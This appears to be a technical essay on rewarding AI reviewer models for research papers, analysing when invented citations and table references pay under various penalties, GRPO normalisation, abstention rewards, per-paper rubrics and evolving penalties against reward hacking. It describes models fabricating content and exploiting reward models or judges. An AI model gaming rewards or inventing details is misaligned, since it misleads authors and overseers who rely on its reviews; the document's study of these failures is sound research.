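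Suggested fixes are harder to test for research papers than for software, because an experiment worth running may come out either way, while a software test has a known correct result, such as a function returning "false" for invalid input. Running the experiment can show that the suggestion is feasible and what resources it requires, but judging its usefulness requires knowing in advance what each result would mean.

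### A test procedure

The following procedure checks a suggested fix for all four problems:

1. Restate the weakness without mentioning the fix, and write down what an adequate fix would have to achieve.
2. List the data, code, computing power and time that the suggestion requires.
3. Search the whole paper, including the appendices, for the proposed experiment.
4. State which result would change the paper's conclusion and which would leave it standing.
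5. Run the fix if the materials are available and the cost is acceptable.

Suppose a reviewer model writes of the paper with the 0.4-point gain, "Repeat both systems with five random seeds and report the standard deviation." The weakness is that the gain may be no larger than ordinary variation between runs. An adequate fix would measure that variation or remove the claim that the new system is better.

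The authors already have one run of each system, so they need eight more. If each run occupies their only machine for three days, the work takes 24 days, which is too long for a two-week reply period but feasible for a later revision. The tester should record a deadline along with the estimate, and answer "unknown" if the paper doesn't report training times. Such estimates take work even with the code. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) notes that finding the code behind one table in a large repository can require substantial investigation. In the system it describes, authors are asked to declare where the code is and what it needs.

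The tester searches the paper for an existing experiment in the same way as for missing content, as described in the previous section. If the review asks for five seeds and the paper reports only three, the tester should return that passage and ask whether the two extra seeds would matter.

The fourth step can reveal that a sensible-looking fix is too small. Suppose that the scores of each system have a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, and the average gain over five runs remains 0.4. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is then:

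0.4 ± 2.306 × 0.3 × √(2/5) = 0.4 ± 0.44

The interval runs from −0.04 to 0.84, so the authors still couldn't rule out a gain of zero. Five runs would be enough if the standard deviation were 0.1, because the interval would then run from 0.25 to 0.55. With the larger variation, the authors would need about ten runs per system for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4. That means 18 more runs, or 54 days on their machine. A better suggestion might be to run a few seeds first, then decide whether to continue or soften the claim.

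For the last step, a tester can borrow rules from *FactReview* by Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), a system that runs a paper's code to verify its claims. Before each run, the system writes a plan with the commands, the reported values and any missing code, data or model weights, and the user then approves the plan and its estimated cost. It trains models only to test a paper's central claims, and only if the training fits the budget. In the main evaluation, the budget was 60 minutes and 10 million tokens per paper, which would rule out the eight training runs in the example.

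Yue and colleagues count a result as evidence only if the dataset, metric and model all match those in the paper's claim. Their system may repair file paths or missing software up to three times, but it may not alter the experiment to make it run. A test of a suggested fix should match the paper in everything except what the suggestion changes, which in this example is the random seed. A crash alone doesn't show that the suggestion is infeasible, because outdated software may have caused it.

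### What a program can test and what needs an expert

| Question | Automatic test | Where an expert is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper already contain it? | Text search, then a judge model that reads every section | Partial matches |
| Can the authors do it? | Look up datasets and code, estimate running time and cost | Private data, laboratory work, patients, or a budget that only the authors know |
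| Is it valid? | Look for known mistakes, such as choosing a model on the test data; run the code | Assumptions specific to the field, new methods, most proofs |
| Would it resolve the weakness? | Tests for code, or a sample-size calculation if the likely variation is known | Whether the result would change a reader's conclusion |

Searching the paper for the suggested experiment is the easiest of these checks to automate and should come first, since the other checks are unnecessary if the experiment is already there. Resource estimates can then rule out plainly infeasible suggestions, although only the authors can confirm whether borderline ones are feasible.

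Judge models can flag doubtful cases on the last two questions, but the *AbGen* results are a reason not to let them decide alone. An expert could review every suggestion that calls for weeks of work and a random sample of the rest. The expert should see the restated weakness and write down what a fix would require before reading the model's suggestion, as the independent reviewers did in the *ActReview* study.

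## How should the checks enter the reward?

A check that finds most fabrications can still fail in training if its result carries too little weight, and it can do harm if it carries too much. Developers can build a check into the reward in three main ways:

- Zeroing: a failed check sets the comment's whole reward to zero, as a hard constraint does.
- Subtraction: a failed check costs a fixed number of points, and the comment keeps the rest.
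- Verified credit: a detail earns points only if it passes a check, and a failure costs nothing more than the missing points.

### When does invention pay?

The specificity formula scored the honest comment about a single dataset at 1.0 and the invented comment about Table 9 at 4.7. Suppose a check catches a share p of invented comments and the developer sets the reward for those caught to zero. An invented comment then earns 4.7 × (1 − p) on average, which exceeds the honest comment's 1.0 until p reaches 1 − 1/4.7, or about 79%.

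If a caught comment scores −2 instead of 0, the average score for invented comments is 4.7 × (1 − p) − 2p, where p is the share the check catches. Invention then increases the reward until p reaches 3.7/6.7, or about 55%.

Taking 2 points off the comment's score is much weaker, because a caught comment keeps 2.7 points and still scores higher than the honest one. A subtracted penalty has to be larger than the 3.7 points a comment gains from the invention.

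| What happens to a caught comment | Its reward | Share the check must catch |
|---|---|---|
| Reward set to zero | 0 | 79% |
| Reward set to −2 | −2 | 55% |
| 2 points subtracted | 2.7 | Invention pays even at 100% |
| 5 points subtracted | −0.3 | 74% |

Verified credit depends on how the program treats details it can't check. The invented comment's proposed experiment contains the terms LR and CI and the numbers 0.00003 and 5, none of which the program can compare with the paper. If these details keep their combined 1.6 points, the invented comment scores higher than the honest one even when the check catches every false statement about the paper. The settings of a proposed fix therefore need a separate score.

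Verified credit also never penalizes invention. If a model adds a fake table reference worth 1 point to the honest comment, and the check catches such references with probability p, the average reward rises from 1 to 2 − p, which is a gain unless the check is perfect. With zeroing, a caught fake reference reduces the whole comment's reward to zero, so adding one raises the average reward only if the check catches fewer than half of such references.

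#### The effect of GRPO's division

These thresholds apply to versions of GRPO that don't divide by the group's standard deviation. With the division, the size of the penalty matters much less. In a group of seven honest comments worth 1.0 each and one invented comment, the invented one has an advantage of +2.65 if the check misses it and −2.65 if the check catches it, whether the penalty reduces its reward to 0, −2 or −20. Training therefore favours invention until the check catches half of the cases, however harsh the penalty.

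If the honest scores range from 0.5 to 1.5, as in the earlier example, the threshold is 58% with zeroing and 50% with a reward of −2. A developer who relies on large penalties should leave out the division.

#### A flat penalty in a reviewer model

Su and colleagues subtract from the reward when a review cites outside references that don't appear in the search log. The rule seems to give +1 for a clean reference list and −1 otherwise. If so, the average scores imply that about 9% of reviews had a clean list before training and 93% afterwards.

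The penalty is the same for one fabricated reference as for five, so adding more to a review that already has one incurs no further penalty under this rule. The reward limits this problem by also restricting the number of references, typically to between two and five, and penalising repeated citations. Zeroing the score makes the problem worse, because if all eight outputs in a group contain an invention, they all score zero and GRPO can't favour the one with the fewest. A separate penalty for each invention would preserve that difference.

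### When the check is wrong

Suppose a quote check wrongly rejects 5% of genuine quotations and its errors are independent. A comment with four genuine quotations then passes only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). The table gives the average reward for an honest comment worth 1.0, assuming that extra quotations don't raise its score.

| Genuine quotations | Chance that all pass | Average reward with zeroing | Average if a failure scores −2 |
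|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.60 | −0.20 |

With zeroing, another quotation is worth including only if it raises the comment's score by more than about 5% (1/0.95). A model trained this way therefore learns to quote less, which makes its comments harder to check. With verified credit, the four quotations earn 95% of their points on average, and adding a genuine one never lowers the reward.

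The penalties that best deter invention therefore also discourage honest quotation the most. Developers can reduce the conflict by making false rejections rarer, for example by searching a second extraction of the PDF before applying a penalty. They can also penalize only the comment that contains the failure. If one failure zeroed the whole review, an honest review of ten comments with four quotations each would pass only 13% of the time.

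### Criticisms with nothing to quote

If the reward gives credit only for verified passages, a criticism such as "The paper never compares the method with a simple linear baseline" gets no credit, because there is no passage to verify. A model could then stop making such criticisms or attach irrelevant quotations to them.

A developer can instead have the reviewer model label a comment as a claim that something is missing from the paper. The comment would then earn credit if a search of the whole paper finds nothing that contradicts it, and a quotation would not raise its score.

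The reviewer model must also read the paper before making such a claim. *ProReviewer* deducts a point when its model tries to finish before opening every main section. The model may still misunderstand what it opened, and it could miss an experiment in an appendix.

### Rewarding silence

A reviewer model also needs the option to make no criticism. Unless that option earns more reward than an invented criticism, training will not favor it.

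For short factual questions, *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. With only two reward levels, abstaining and answering wrongly both score −1, so GRPO can't reinforce one over the other.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) makes the reward for abstaining adjustable. If that reward is *a*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. This threshold is 50% when *a* is 0 and 75% when *a* is 0.5.

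*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes further and rewards an expression of uncertainty as much as a correct answer. After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of the factual questions in PopQA and 27.5% of the difficult science questions in GPQA. Its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The model could have earned the maximum reward by always abstaining, but training also penalised it for moving away from the starting model, which favoured keeping the correct answers it already gave.

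A model can also learn to abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Each such group pushes the model towards abstaining, so it may stop answering before it learns to find correct answers. Once every output in a group is an abstention, the rewards are equal and GRPO provides no learning signal. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives such a trap from theory. It proposes a remedy similar to rewarding a model both for being right and for stating its confidence accurately. A reviewer model could similarly attach a confidence level to each criticism.

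#### Abstention in a reviewer model

In *ActReview*'s test of absent weaknesses, reinforcement learning cut the share of invented weaknesses from 28.6% to 21.7%. The extra caution increased wrong "None" answers only slightly, from 3.8% to 4.6% of 1,000 cases where human reviewers had raised the weakness.

The remaining errors would still matter in a full review, where the model has to consider 17 kinds of weakness one at a time. If a paper had three of them, then at these rates the model would, on average, comment on 2.9 of those and invent 3.0 of the other 14, so about half of its criticisms would be false. The test may also have been easier than a real review, because the team preferred absent weaknesses unlike those the reviewers had raised.

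The model probably didn't learn this caution directly from the reward, because "None" was never the right answer in training. That answer would meet few of the rubric's requirements and score close to zero, the same as a comment found to contain invented content. A simple improvement would be to add training cases where "None" is correct and reward that answer.

### Rubrics written for each paper

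*ActReview* takes about a tenth of its 40,000 training cases for reinforcement learning and prepares a rubric for each one in advance:

1. The fine-tuned model writes several outputs at different settings of randomness, which reveal its usual mistakes.
2. The team adds a reference comment based on the human review and another written by GPT-5.4.
3. GPT-5.4 compares these outputs, with passages from the paper in view, and writes hard constraints and weighted requirements. The weights add up to 1.
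4. The team freezes the rubric.

During training, GPT-5.4 scores the output from 1 to 5 on each requirement about meaning, and a program checks the requirements about format. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores after they are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, scores of 5, 3 and 1 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 the reward is 0.65.

One sample rubric is for a paper on point clouds, which are sets of points that describe a shape in space. A general rubric would give credit for requesting more quantitative results. This one gives credit for pointing out that the paper judges an experiment on artificial data only by eye and doesn't test the method on noisy or partly hidden shapes. It also penalises stock complaints about missing baselines that don't fit the paper.

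#### How much did they help?

The team compared the paper-specific rubrics with two simpler rewards. One used a single rubric for all papers, and the other had GPT-5.4 rate the output directly without a specific rubric. GPT-5.4 also scored the trained models:

| Training | Accuracy of claims | Claims overall | Actionability of suggestions | Suggestions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
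| One rubric for all papers | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| Direct rating | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| Rubric for each paper | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

The shared rubric did worse than fine-tuning alone on three of the four measures. The paper-specific rubrics did best on all four and raised actionability from 65.2 to 77.6. But direct rating, which doesn't require constructing a rubric, also produced more than half of each improvement.

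The judges for the two simpler rewards received passages from the paper, and the shared rubric included an instruction to give invented content a very low score. Access to passages and this instruction were therefore not enough to improve accuracy. The table gives one score per setting, so some of the smaller differences could be chance variation between training runs.

### Who enforces the ban on invented content?

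The instructions for writing the rubrics list invented paper content as an example of what a hard constraint should forbid. The sample rubric for claims bans unsupported tasks, datasets and baselines. The hard constraints in the sample rubric for suggestions include no such ban and cover only the required parts and references to the authors' reply.

It is unclear how the ban works in practice. *ActReview* states that fixed rules check the hard constraints and that GPT-5.4 judges requirements about meaning. A simple program can check whether claims are numbered or whether the output contains the word "rebuttal". But to decide whether a dataset is "unsupported", it would need at least a list of the datasets in the paper under review and their alternative names, and *ActReview* doesn't describe one. GPT-5.4 can't decide this during scoring either, because it doesn't see the paper under review.

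The reward can still discourage some invented content. GPT-5.4 had passages from the paper when it wrote the rubric, so the requirements contain facts about the paper, and a comment about something else will score poorly. But a comment that makes the expected criticism and adds a false table number could get full marks.

The team suggests that the hard penalty for invented claims helps explain why the model answered "None" correctly more often after reinforcement learning. The reward comparison can't confirm this, because no variant keeps the paper-specific requirements while dropping the hard constraints. A program could enforce part of the ban on invented claims by checking quotes and locations.

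### One model as author, grader and examiner

GPT-5.4 rewrote the training comments, wrote the rubrics, scored the outputs during training and judged the results. The reviewer model may therefore have learned to write reviews that GPT-5.4 in particular scores highly.

To test whether the training had exploited a quirk of GPT-5.4 alone, the team had Claude, which had played no part in the training, judge the same 200 cases that GPT-5.4 and human annotators had judged. The win rates from Claude's judgements differed from the human ones by an average of 1.88 percentage points, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 1.81. If the training had exploited such a quirk, GPT-5.4 should have favoured the model more than the other judges did.

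The judges' verdicts on individual cases are less reassuring. The table shows how often each pair gave the same overall verdict.

| Pair of judges | Claims | Suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and humans | 81.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude and humans | 81.7% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude | 86.5% | 83.2% |

The two language models agreed with each other more than either agreed with people, especially on claims. They may share some mistakes, so a second language model can't replace human raters. The cross-check also didn't cover the comparison of rewards, so the rise from 65.2 to 77.6 is based only on GPT-5.4's scores. The blind human study of suggested fixes found a result in the same direction.

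### Penalties that change during training

A fixed rubric can penalise only the mistakes its author expected. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes Dynalize, a system that writes new penalties while a model is training. Baldo and colleagues tested it on counselling replies and short stories, using reward models trained to predict which of two texts people would prefer.

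Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs with their scores and looks for bad habits among those that score above their group's average. It can add one penalty at a time and must find the habit in at least two groups. A smaller judge model then checks every output against the current list:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

The system retires a penalty when none of the sampled outputs triggers it any more.

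In the table, the counselling benchmark runs from 1 to 6 and the writing benchmark from 0 to 100.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Writing, best | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark results fell. About 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Two other judge models confirmed the advantage in counselling.

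Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model itself by adding about 15,000 training pairs that showed the bad habits. When they trained again, the model found mostly different ways to exploit the new version, which is a reason to keep looking for new exploits after fixing the known ones.

The method can find a habit only after the model has started to show it. Most of the habits it found, such as stacked questions, were visible in the output itself. But to detect that a reviewer model keeps citing tables that don't exist, both the language model that writes the penalties and the judge that applies them would need the papers as well as the comments.

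Retiring penalties for fabrication is also risky. In the writing experiment, the system had to bring back a penalty for excessive length 20 steps after first adding it. Checks for invented quotations and locations should stay in place throughout training, with evolving penalties added to them.

### Judges and audits outside the reward

At least one judge should take no part in training. Mahmoud and colleagues used such judges to detect the undeserved credit in their experiments. For review comments, this judge should have the full paper and look for specific faults.

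General preference is a poor substitute. Annotators in Su and colleagues' study compared machine-written reviews with human ones:

| System | Preferred to the human review | Score for references found in the search log |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | −0.46 |
| Trained model | 85% | 0.86 |
| Same model before training | 80% | −0.82 |

The annotators' preferences hardly reflected the large differences in the reference score. All the win rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests each system may have had as few as 20 comparisons, so the exact order of the systems means little. But people who choose the better review overall may not notice its invented references, or may not give them much weight.

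Human auditors should check individual quotations, claims and fixes, starting with the comments that earned the highest rewards. Suppose a model writes 1,000 comments, and ten contain inventions that the checks missed and that raised their rewards. A random sample of 50 comments has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten. If those ten earned the highest rewards, auditing the top 50 would cover them all.

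The auditors can't tell how common fabrication is from the highest-scoring comments alone, so they also need a random sample. A separate sample of comments that the checks rejected would show how often the checks are wrong.

### A proposed reward

The following reward combines these parts. It is a proposal, not a tested system, and its numbers are only starting points. Each comment receives one of four results:

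| Result of the checks | Score |
|---|---|
| A quotation or cited location is missing from two separate extractions of the paper | −2 |
| The paper contradicts or already answers the criticism | −1 |
| The checks can't settle the matter, the criticism is trivial, or the model makes no comment | 0 |
| The full paper supports the criticism | 0.5 to 1 |

A supported criticism earns 0.5, even without a suggested fix. A fix can add up to 0.25 for being clear and up to another 0.25 for being feasible and likely to resolve the weakness. Quotations and numbers earn nothing on their own. If the criticism is that something is missing from the paper, a search of the whole paper replaces the supporting quotation. The review's reward is the sum of its five highest positive comment scores and all its negative ones.

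An invented comment that fools every check gets a reward of at most 1, compared with 0.5 for a plain honest comment. If a caught invention gets −2, inventing has a higher expected reward than plain honesty only until the checks catch a share p of 17% of inventions, where 1 − 3p = 0.5. Under the specificity formula, with the same −2 reward, that threshold is 55%. The whole improvement comes from the smaller reward gap between modest and detailed comments. The calculation assumes that GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

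The score of −1 also discourages guessing. Since silence scores 0, a criticism without a fix is worth making only if the model has at least a two-thirds chance of being right. With a perfect fix, the threshold is one half. To avoid training the model to stay silent too often, developers should start from a fine-tuned model that already finds real weaknesses and monitor how often it stays silent on papers with known flaws.

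Rejecting a quotation only when two text extractions both fail to match it protects genuine quotations. If each extraction independently led to 5% of genuine quotations being rejected, requiring both to fail would reduce that to 0.25%, and a comment with four genuine quotations would pass 99% of the time. In practice, the gain would be smaller because the same damaged page could cause errors in both extractions.

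Training could begin with the checks a program can perform and add the judge model later. *ProReviewer* used this order, and the share of its outputs that were valid, correctly formatted reviews rose from 29.2% to 98.7% during reinforcement learning. Rubrics written for each paper could help the judge recognise which criticisms matter, and evolving penalties could target new habits. Penalties can cancel each other, as they did in the HERALD experiments, so a developer should first swap one fault for another in finished comments and confirm that no swap raises the reward.
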